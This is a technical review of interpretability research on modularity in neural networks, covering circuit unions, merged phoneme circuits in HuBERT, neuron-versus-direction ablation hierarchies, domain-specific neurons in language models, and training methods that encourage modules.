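The heads selected on symbols clearly matter for the reports, but both tasks require a "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues accept that these heads might produce the answer word rather than process the evidence. In a further experiment with symbols, they selected heads using the answer words "various" and "successful", then changed the words. Removing these heads eliminated 77% of the effect of the symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads selected separately for each of these new pairs eliminated 81% and 64%, respectively. The answer words therefore account for part of the apparent sharing, but probably not all of it, since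 removing the original heads still had a considerable effect with "cat" and "dog".

### Joining two circuits

If circuits are separate parts, putting two of them together should preserve what each one does and might add something new. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by keeping every neuron that belonged to either of two circuits. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits performed echo with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit could do so alone. The union of swap and repeat had more mixed results:

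| Circuit | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Union of both | 13% | 0% | 56% | 84% | 31% |

The union gained some ability to reverse and shift strings, but it lost the ability to repeat them, even though it contained the entire repeat circuit. Each circuit works when the network's other neurons are held at fixed average values, but restoring the neurons of another circuit can disturb it, which would not happen if the circuits were independent modules.

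The gains are also less surprising than they look, because the full model already performs all ten operations and each input still specifies which one to perform. Adding neurons to a circuit brings it closer to the full model, so it may regain abilities regardless of which neurons are added. Showing that the second circuit matters in particular would require comparing the union with the first circuit plus an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

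Unions of subnetworks may work better in networks trained to be sparse. When Shi and colleagues combined the weight masks for several of their arithmetic rules, the combined subnetworks kept much of their accuracy on those rules but did worse on the others.

### Subnetworks trained to be combined

An older approach splits an image classifier into one module per class and builds new classifiers from the modules. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* reports that this reduced accuracy by an average of 2.3% when modules were reused and 0.5% when they were replaced. In *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026) instead train subnetworks to combine well.

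Each subnetwork is trained to recognise a set of classes. For an image from one of these classes, the training target puts all the probability on the correct class. For any other image, the target gives every class the same probability. The loss is the KL divergence between this target and the subnetwork's output. To make the subnetwork sparse, the method repeats the cycle of training, deleting and resetting weights that Zhou and colleagues studied.

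The equal probabilities matter when the subnetworks' outputs are averaged. Suppose there are four classes. Subnetwork A recognises classes 1 and 2, and subnetwork B recognises classes 3 and 4. For an image of class 1, A gives the classes scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0. If B has been trained to give equal scores to all four classes when an image is outside its own, the average still favours class 1. If B has been trained only on its own classes, it might give 0, 0, 6 and 0. The averages are then 2, 0, 3 and 0, so the combined answer is class 3, which is wrong.

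Caso and colleagues also combine subnetworks by adding their weights, which produces a single network. This is riskier. Suppose that two subnetworks each pass an input x through the same hidden neuron, one with weights u₁ and u₂ and the other with v₁ and v₂. Separately, they compute u₁u₂x and v₁v₂x. Adding the weights gives

(u₁ + v₁)(u₂ + v₂)x = (u₁u₂ + v₁v₂ + u₁v₂ + v₁u₂)x,

and the last two products belong to neither subnetwork. They vanish if the subnetworks use different hidden neurons, which is more likely when both are sparse.

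Caso and colleagues check for interference by starting with one set of weights, gradually adding the other, and then gradually removing the first. The subnetworks are mode-connected if the loss along this path never rises above a straight line between the losses at its two ends. When they added the ten Fashion-MNIST classes one after another, the loss hardly rose above the line for most of the sequence, but there was mild interference in the last steps.

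The combined networks often matched a network trained on all the classes. Adding the weights was enough for simple datasets such as MNIST, but complex ones required averaging the outputs. Averaging reveals little about shared parts, because the subnetworks still run separately and only their outputs are combined. It also requires all the subnetworks to score the same list of classes. Like networks with built-in modules, these subnetworks don't show what ordinary training produces.

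### From phonemes to syllables

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) combined many more subnetworks, all from the existing speech model HuBERT, to identify syllables made of one consonant and one vowel in either order. They learned masks over HuBERT's weights and connections for 39 English phonemes (15 vowels and 24 consonants). Each masked network only had to decide whether its phoneme occurred in a recorded syllable.

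Simply taking the union of two masks worked badly. Some circuits kept 2 or 3% of the weights and others 15 to 20%, so the denser circuit dominated. Weights that helped one phoneme could also harm the recognition of another. Wei and colleagues therefore merge circuits one matrix at a time:

1. Propose that the phonemes use the union of their masks for this matrix, with scale factors to compensate for the differences in density.
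2. Test every phoneme in the group. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false detections, may be at most 0.02 lower than before merging.
3. If every phoneme passes, share the matrix. Otherwise, keep the previous arrangement.

The procedure first merges single circuits into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. It stores the result as a tree, so two phonemes that share a matrix go on sharing it even if a larger group later fails the test. On the task of telling the 15 vowels apart, the order of merging made a difference:

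| System | Vowel accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole HuBERT model | 86.4% |
| Separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Merged in pairs, then in larger groups | 81.8% |
| Merged by adding one circuit at a time | 77.9% |

The merged circuits reached 64.8% accuracy on whole syllables, compared with 66.0% for the same system with separate circuits. For 99.5% of the matrices, at least some of the phonemes shared a mask, and for 30.3%, all the phonemes in a tree shared one.

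The small loss shows that the circuits can be merged with little harm. It is weaker evidence that the phonemes already relied on the same parts of HuBERT, because the procedure imposes sharing wherever it does no harm. A matrix can count as shared even if the original masks had no weights in common there. Merging each circuit with random masks of the same density would show how much sharing is possible in HuBERT generally, but Wei and colleagues did not include this comparison. The scale factors of 0.05 to 5 also give the method some of the freedom that masks of zeros and ones are meant to exclude.

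The ability to identify syllables comes partly from outside the merged circuits. A separate circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the system then puts the best matches from the vowel and consonant trees in that order. This works because all the phoneme circuits produce the same kind of output, a confidence that can be compared with a threshold. Unlike the unions of Mondorf and colleagues, the merged circuits don't have to pass intermediate results to one another.

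### Predicting failures

If a model solves a task with parts it also uses elsewhere, its failures should be predictable from its activations. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 language models with up to 32 billion weights. The models added and subtracted numbers written in digits or in English, Spanish or Italian words.

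For each format, they estimated how much each feedforward neuron contributed to the model's preference for its own answer over the one it gave when plus and minus signs were swapped. Because they used the model's own answers, they could do this even when most of those answers were wrong. They defined the circuit for a format as the top 1% of neurons.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the circuit for digits |
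|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is far above chance. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.58. The correlation for Italian, 0.47, was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

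The circuit for digits also helped de Varda and colleagues predict which individual problems a model would solve. When the circuit's neurons contributed little to an answer in words, the answer was almost always wrong. When they contributed a lot, the answer was more likely to be right but could still be wrong. This makes sense if the circuit is necessary for the calculation but other steps, such as reading the number words, can also go wrong.

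De Varda and colleagues tested whether the circuit merely reflects the model's confidence by comparing several predictors of correctness in Llama-3.1-8B. In English, the circuit's contribution explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness, and the model's uncertainty about its next word explained 11.9%. The figures were 5.3% and 20.4% in Spanish, and 6.0% and 11.1% in Italian. Uncertainty was the better predictor, but the circuit added information in all three languages. The circuit also did at least as well as probes trained on thousands of problems written in digits.

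The output format is harder to rule out. The circuit probably includes neurons that help write the answer as well as neurons that calculate it, so a low contribution could mean the model began its answer in an unusual way, not that it failed to add. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which neurons the formats share but did not establish what those neurons compute.

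## Neurons, weights or directions as the unit of modularity

The tests so far were mostly for modules made of neurons, attention heads or weights. The result can depend on the choice of unit, because two functions may share every neuron and still be completely separable, like the sum and the difference in the six-neuron network.

### Two functions in the same two neurons

Suppose a network carries two independent signals, p and q, in two neurons:

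n1 = 0.8p − 0.6q and n2 = 0.6p + 0.8q.

Two outputs recover the signals exactly:

0.8n1 + 0.6n2 = p and −0.6n1 + 0.8n2 = q.

On a graph with n1 on one axis and n2 on the other, p moves the network's activity along one line and q moves it along another, at right angles to the first. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees lines them up with p and q. To remove p, one rotates the axes, sets the p coordinate to zero and rotates back. With p = 10 and q = 5, the results are:

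| Removed | n1 | n2 | Output for p | Output for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Neuron n1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Neuron n2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Direction of p | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Direction of q | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Removing either neuron spoils both outputs, while removing the two directions gives a perfect double dissociation.

Whether a weight mask can separate p and q depends on the connections. It could if p and q reach the neurons through separate connections, as in the LSTM gate example. But if another layer copies n1 and n2 unchanged, each of its two weights carries both signals, so no mask over those weights can separate them.

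A rotation works only if the two directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that n1 = p + 0.6q and n2 = 0.8q, with outputs n1 − 0.75n2 = p and 1.25n2 = q. For the same signals, n1 is 13 and n2 is 4. Setting n2 to zero removes q but changes the output for p from 10 to 13, and no single rotation makes it possible to remove each signal without changing the other. A linear map, which can also stretch and skew the graph, can turn n1 and n2 back into p and q. If q is then set to zero and the map is reversed, n1 is 10 and n2 is 0, so the output for p stays at 10.

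Separate directions don't guarantee separate computations, because a network applies its activation function to each neuron individually. In the first example, p = 0 and q = 5 give n1 = −3 and n2 = 4. If the network turns negative values into zero, n1 becomes 0 and the outputs become 2.4 for p and 3.2 for q, so part of q now appears in the output for p. Testing whether such mixing matters requires removing a direction and running the network.

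### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues turn these possibilities into a hierarchy. They multiply the list of a layer's activations, h, by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. The levels differ in what Q may do:

- At the level of neurons, Q can only reorder them, so each function needs its own set of neurons.
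- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the activations.
- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. This number is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. Without a limit, Q could magnify a tiny difference between two nearly parallel directions.

Every reordering is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is linear. The most restrictive of these three classes that can separate the two functions therefore describes how the network arranges them.

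For recurrent networks, which update a running state at each time step, Saha and colleagues fit Q together with a linear readout for each block. The fit favors blocks that contain enough information to perform their own tasks. They then run the network itself on new trials, setting one block to zero at every time step, and measure accuracy on both tasks.

Their double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. For example, they trained ten networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. The average accuracies were:

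| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.28. Only linear maps achieved an index this high. Choosing neurons or rotating the activations gave values near zero, however many dimensions the blocks had. The separation is incomplete, since both tasks also depend on the remainder (last row).

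### Recurrent networks that seemed not to be modular

In the main test, one network of 256 neurons learned 11 tasks from earlier work in computational neuroscience, with over 95% accuracy on each. Saha and colleagues trained some networks with the softplus activation function, which gives only positive values, and others with tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1.

They compared two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. The dissociation indices were:

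| Unit | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The earlier work had judged tanh networks non-modular because their neurons took part in many tasks. It compared the variances of a neuron's activity in tasks A and B, V_A and V_B, using (V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B). Saha and colleagues count a neuron as specialised if this value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means the variance in one task is more than three times that in the other. By this standard, 74% of the softplus neurons were specialised, but only 30% of the tanh neurons. Removing the most selective tanh neurons produced no double dissociation, and a search for a better assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08.

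Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, had already suggested that tanh networks contain clusters "not aligned to unit axes". They attribute the difference to the sign of the activations. A network does better if computations that could interfere use directions at right angles. Two directions, each a list with one number per neuron, are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. If no entry can be negative, this happens only when no neuron is active in both lists. With negative values, the products can cancel, as they do for (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), so the two computations can share every neuron.

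In networks with positive activations, Driscoll and colleagues found clusters of neurons that they could remove selectively. Silencing one cluster, for example, impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) also found that tanh networks differed from networks with two activation functions that never give negative values. The sign of the activations is probably not the whole explanation, though, because in the work that introduced the 11 tasks, most networks whose activations were never negative but levelled off at 1 formed few clusters too.

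Saha and colleagues got their positive results from a pair of tasks chosen because they have nothing in common. They also tested two pairs with shared computations, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The highest index for these pairs was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The index can be zero even when the tasks don't use exactly the same parts. For example, if one task needs everything the other needs and a memory as well, removing the memory may harm only the task that needs it, but removing the comparison harms both.

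### Whether the fitted map imposes the separation

Masks can create functions that a network didn't have, and a fitted map might also do this. This is less of a problem in the recurrent networks, because applying Q and then reversing it leaves the activations unchanged if no block is set to zero, so the map adds no computation of its own. Accuracy also depends on the network's own output, not on the readouts used to fit the map.

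A flexible enough map could find an apparent separation in any network, so Saha and colleagues tested for this in the ten networks that report motion or colour. The fitted maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers.

These controls show that a flexible fitting procedure is not enough on its own to produce separation, but neither control is a very demanding test. A random direction is unlikely to match anything the network uses, and there is no function to fit when the answers are shuffled. The failures on tasks with shared computations are better evidence, because the same procedure was run with the correct answers and still found almost no separation.

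The values of the index depend partly on the search for each map. During fitting, Saha and colleagues saved the version of each map that scored best on a rough measure of dissociation, and tested it on new trials. In softplus networks, the linear map scored lower than the rotation, 0.70 against 0.73. Since every rotation is also a linear map, the search can't have found the best linear map.

As with masks, researchers also have to choose the functions before they look for directions. A network's neurons are the same whichever tasks are studied, but each pair of tasks gets its own directions. One set of directions might not separate all 11 tasks at once, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method extends beyond two functions. A direction that works for one pair may be enough for someone who wants to disable one ability and keep the other, but it is weaker evidence that the network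 consists of a fixed set of modules.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also applied the hierarchy to trained vision and language models, but with a weaker test. They tested which images or sentences lay close together within each block, without removing any directions from a running model, and left tests of behaviour to future work. The abstract nevertheless describes content and style in images, and syntax and semantics in sentences, as separating "under subspace ablation".

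For vision, they fitted the maps with pairs of images that shared either a scene or an artistic style. The test set had 100 new scenes, each in 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in the style block and in the content block. The style ratio is the share of same-style neighbours in the style block divided by the share in the content block, and the content ratio is the equivalent for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, were:

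| Unit | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Directions after a rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Directions after a linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Several other kinds of vision model showed the same pattern. The ResNets were the main exception, with both ratios below 1.3 even after a linear map.

The language test checked whether the syntax block could pick out a sentence with the same grammar but different words, and whether the semantics block could pick out a paraphrase. Each score is 0 if both blocks do equally well and 1 if only the intended block succeeds. In GPT-2 XL, both scores were 0 for neurons. After a rotation, the scores were 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for semantics, and after a linear map they were 0.95 and 0.79.

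Controls again suggest that the maps don't create these differences. With random content and style labels, both ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1. The method also correctly failed to separate the content of handwritten digits from their category, since the content determines the category. But some linear maps in the vision experiments stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, so the limit on stretching was not always strict. An untrained vision model would be another useful control, because colour and texture may be easy to separate from shape before training.

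Even a perfect score would show only that the two kinds of information occupy different directions, not that the model uses them. In the recurrent networks that report motion or colour, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted each signal. These directions explained 77% of the variation in motion and 76% of that in colour, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network didn't need that direction to perform the task.

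### Groups of neurons that are active together

The same distinction applies to research on large language models, much of which began with neurons' activity. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* and other work from 2023 and 2024 found that models without built-in experts contained groups of neurons that behaved like experts, each active for a particular function. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these groups overlapped considerably.

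Yu and colleagues searched for non-overlapping groups of neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They recorded how strongly every neuron responded to a set of instructions, then divided the neurons and instructions into matching groups. They scored each division by the average activity of neurons on the instructions in their own group, multiplied by a measure of balance that is low if any group is very small. Without the balance measure, nearly everything could end up in one large group. Their algorithm moves one neuron or instruction at a time to the group that most improves the score, until no move improves it.

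To test the groups, they had a simple classifier predict an instruction's category, such as mathematics or translation, from only the average activity of each group. With ten groups in the largest model, a logistic classifier was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when the groups came from the best of five standard clustering methods. With 15 groups, the figures were 82.4% and 79.1%.

These groups are disjoint because the method assigns each neuron to exactly one of them. Yu and colleagues chose this to simplify the problem, and they acknowledge that a neuron may take part in several functions. The classifier can decode the category from the groups' activity, but Yu and colleagues did not report switching a group off to see whether the model lost one function and kept the others.

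### Languages that come apart and subjects that don't

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, removed neurons from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They compared a division of text into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code with a division into four academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

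For each neuron, they measured its average activity in the four domains and calculated each domain's share of the total, which is 25% for a neuron with no preference. They ignored the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall and set to zero the 2% with the strongest preference for one domain. They then measured the resulting damage and subtracted the damage done by removing the same number of random neurons.

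Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model had a share above 60% for one language or for code. Removing a domain's neurons raised average prediction error on that domain by 1.82 nats in the smallest model and 3.37 in the largest. An increase of 3.37 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 29. The average effect on the other three domains was almost zero in every model.

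For academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60%. Removing a subject's neurons harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a lack of modularity, though a ratio above 1 could reflect a weak preference. A linear classifier could still tell from the activations which subject a question belonged to, with more than 85% accuracy.

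The sets of neurons for different languages had an intersection over union (IoU) below 0.003, but this adds little evidence of separate functions because each neuron's shares add up to 100%, so a neuron with a high share for Chinese can't also have a high share for code. The sets for different subjects also barely overlapped, with a maximum IoU of 0.016, but removing them didn't separate the subjects.

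The neurons that Armstrong and colleagues selected using code also affected performance on mathematics, so "code" doesn't fully describe their function. Removing them lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 13 points in Llama but had little effect in the other two models. With only 150 problems, small differences are uncertain, but the effect of the code neurons was large in all three models.

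### Whether the training data explains the difference

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much kinds of training data overlap in their tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Chinese text and computer code consist largely of different tokens, so training on one can repeatedly change some weights without much effect on those needed for the other. Questions about biology and physics share most of their words and grammar, so training on them changes largely the same weights. On this view, removable groups form only where kinds of training data use largely different tokens.

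This explanation is plausible, but no models were trained on differently divided data to test it. The language comparison also measured damage by how well the model predicted text, while the subject comparison used accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which all depend on some of the same skills. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, so removing them might impair the model's ability to produce words in those languages more than its ability to understand them.

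*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides evidence against the strong form of the explanation. It covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, the experimenters selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the answer and replaced their activations with those from a similar problem with a different answer. The average drops in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, were:

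| Neurons selected for | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average drop was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Some very similar tasks, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, raise the within-domain average. But the physical tasks, the social tasks and most of the language tasks, which test grammar and word meaning, are in ordinary English, and the neurons for each of these domains still had selective effects. Differences between tokens can't easily explain this.

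Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies selected neurons. Armstrong and colleagues selected them by activity. The other study estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the change in its activation between two versions of a problem by the answer's sensitivity to that activation. If a neuron's activation changes from 2 to 5 and the sensitivity is 0.4, its score is 1.2. A neuron whose activation is 9 in both versions scores zero. Selecting by activity can therefore include neurons that respond to a subject without affecting the answer, and miss less active neurons that do affect it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on sensitivity might find other neurons. The models also differed greatly in size, and the four academic subjects don't correspond to the four kinds of reasoning.

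Neither study tested directions. The academic subjects might share neurons as p and q do in the rotation example. Removing any set of neurons would then harm several subjects, even if a suitable map could separate them. The classifier's success doesn't settle this, because a decodable direction may have no effect on the model's answers. Testing this would require fitting directions for two subjects, removing each in turn while the model answers questions, and comparing the damage with that from removing random directions.

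## What makes training produce modules

Armstrong and colleagues attributed removable groups of neurons to differences in the training data. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the goals a network has to meet, penalties on its connections, or direct pressure to keep groups of neurons apart.

### Two ideas from simulated evolution

In simulated evolution, a program makes many slightly altered copies of a network, keeps the ones that perform best, and repeats. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) found that modular networks can evolve when the goal keeps changing but every new goal combines the same subgoals. Suppose x depends on the left half of an image and y on the right half, and the goal alternates between "x and y" and "x or y". A network that computes x and y in separate parts only has to change its last step when the goal switches,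 while one that mixes them may have to change most of its connections.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that modular networks can also evolve when selection penalises connections. In the six-neuron network, if o1 only needs to follow a and o2 only needs to follow b, the four cross weights add to the penalty without helping, and removing them leaves two separate channels. But if the outputs must be 10a + 6b and 6a + 10b, both inputs must reach both outputs, however large the penalty.

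Neither idea carries over directly to ordinary training. The goal normally stays fixed, so a network gains nothing from being easy to change. Training usually doesn't penalize connections either, although weight penalties discourage them and pruning removes them. Filan and colleagues cited Clune and colleagues' work as their reason for pruning networks.

### Pushing groups of neurons apart

Filan and colleagues also tried to produce clusters directly, by penalising the eigenvalues that spectral clustering uses. When the k-th smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian is low, the graph divides easily into k groups. In the six-neuron network, the second-smallest eigenvalue and the n-cut are both 0.5, and halving the four cross weights lowers both to 0.29. Eigenvalues normally change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower them along with the task error.

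The experiment penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Because the computation was slow, it used small perceptrons and MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The averages over ten networks per row were:

| Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
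| Plain, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Eigenvalue penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%. Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, which is true only of the unpruned networks. The unpruned penalised networks had higher n-cuts on average than shuffled versions of themselves, so uneven weights alone could explain why their n-cuts were lower than those of networks trained without the penalty.

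Clustered initialisation takes less computation because it acts only once, before training. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the starting weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and the others by 0.6. About one pair in ten shares a tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same. In pruned perceptrons trained on MNIST, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, while test accuracy stayed at about 98%. A milder version had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks. After pruning, none of these networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions.

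Since the tags are random, this result mainly shows that training can preserve groups that were there from the start. It does not show whether the groups have different functions.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested the functions as well. They measure the clusterability of a weight matrix as

C = (sum of w² for weights within clusters) / (sum of w² for all weights).

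For the first layer of the six-neuron network, C is (9 + 9)/(9 + 1 + 1 + 9), or 0.9. Squaring makes a strong connection between clusters count for more than several weak ones. With k equal clusters unrelated to the weights, C is about 1/k. Training then minimises

loss = task error − λC,

where λ sets how much clusterability matters. The clusters are simply equal blocks of neurons, fixed in advance, because choosing them by spectral clustering brought no lasting benefit. The method is effective at separating the wiring. With four clusters in Pythia-70m, a small language model, C rose from 0.24, about chance, to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

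Golechha and colleagues tested for specialisation by running networks with only one cluster switched on, and then with only one switched off. In a clustered network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But arbitrary groups of neurons in networks trained without the clusterability term also specialised in classes. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised in any category of question with or without the term, and the clustered model performed worse. Training for clusterability therefore did not make the groups more specialised, at least for the classes and categories tested.

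This can happen in the six-neuron network. Removing the cross weights from its second layer gives that layer a C of 1 and changes the outputs to 9a + 3b and 3a + 9b. Their sum, 12(a + b), and their difference, 6(a − b), both still depend on both hidden neurons.

The clustered networks had smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognising a given class and counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, the circuits of unclustered networks had 61.25% more parameters on average. The training term acts on connections that make up less than 0.4% of the network, so losing them can't explain the difference by itself.

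However, the count probably exaggerates how much the computation changed. About 97% of the parameters are in one layer, where each of 64 neurons has 4,096 incoming weights. If clustering makes one of these neurons unnecessary for a class, that class's circuit shrinks by thousands of parameters. Several classes may also rely on the same cluster, so a smaller circuit is not necessarily specific to one class.

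### Making every connection costly

A penalty on all the weights doesn't divide them into groups, so the experimenter hasn't predefined any modules that appear under it. Shi and colleagues varied such a penalty in their networks with five arithmetic rules. They scored a weight's importance for a rule by the squared change in that rule's outputs when they silenced the weight, relative to the outputs' usual size.

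They then ask how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of its importance that belong to the five rules, its concentration is

z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

The value of z is 1 for a weight that matters to only one rule, 0.375 for one that matters equally to two, and 0 for one that matters equally to all five. The specialisation score M is the average of z over the selected weights, with more important weights counting more.

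Without a penalty, the median M in the deepest of the three hidden blocks of weights was 0.277 at the end of training. An L1 penalty raised it to 0.481 at strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. Doubling the strength again made no further difference, with a median of 0.874. The first block remained much less specialised. (For these figures, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of silencing each weight from the sensitivity of the outputs, which is faster than silencing every weight in turn.)

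Shi and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference between layers. In a simplified linear model, they prove that an L1 penalty can pick out the right weights for each task if the relevant signals are sufficiently different from the irrelevant ones. Early layers may carry signals that several rules depend on, while later layers may have transformed them into signals easier to tell apart. The proof doesn't cover the training of the actual networks.

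The separate outputs may also account for part of the rise. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected only to the addition outputs, every weight into that neuron can affect only addition and so has a z of 1. The high score would then reflect the separate outputs as well as how the network computes its answers.

At strength 5, an L2 penalty produced larger subnetworks that preserved their own rules less well than those from an L1 penalty of the same strength, and it gave lower values of M in the deeper blocks. An L1 penalty pushes a weight towards zero with the same force whatever its size, while the push from an L2 penalty fades as the weight shrinks. L2 therefore tends to leave many small weights where L1 leaves none. But a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the L1 sum and only 0.01 to the L2 sum, so a stronger L2 penalty might have closed some of the gap.

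Giving one rule more weight in training did not reliably isolate it. Shi and colleagues multiplied the error on one rule by five. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) in this way improved accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising a² or b² improved accuracy on that rule and reduced it on the others on average, but the subnetworks in these networks were less selective.

### Rebuilding a function from extracted parts

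Shi and colleagues also tested whether the extracted subnetworks could be connected in new ways. Unlike Caso and colleagues, they had not trained the subnetworks to be combined. The target was a(a + b), which the network had learned as a rule of its own. They rebuilt it from the subnetworks for other rules, by two routes:

- The addition subnetwork computes a + b. The multiplication subnetwork then receives this result and a.
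- One subnetwork computes a² and another computes ab. The addition subnetwork then adds the two results.

Every number is a string of seven binary digits. Between steps, the experimenters rounded each output to 0 or 1 and fed the result into the next subnetwork. They did not change any weights. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both routes were at least as accurate as the full network computing a(a + b) directly.

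This is good evidence that the subnetworks still perform their rules when they receive new combinations of inputs. It is weaker evidence that sparsity makes recombination possible, because both routes also worked in networks trained without a penalty, though with larger subnetworks. The accuracy also counts single binary digits, so guessing would score 50% if zeros and ones were equally common. The least accurate full network on this rule scored 78%. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven digits right only about 18% of the time.

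The experimenters also did the routing that Csordás and colleagues consider the main obstacle to reuse. One could chain the full network in the same way, running it once to get a + b and again to multiply the result by a. Comparing this with the chained subnetworks would show whether extracting them adds anything.

### Language models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same pressure to transformers trained on Python code, but used a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of a penalty. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tightened the limit during training until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

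The circuit for that task needs only nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in total, including these nine. The circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated, with 283 connections between its six main channels and the rest of the network.

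On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same error on ordinary code. Replacing all activations outside a circuit with their averages preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely harmed it.

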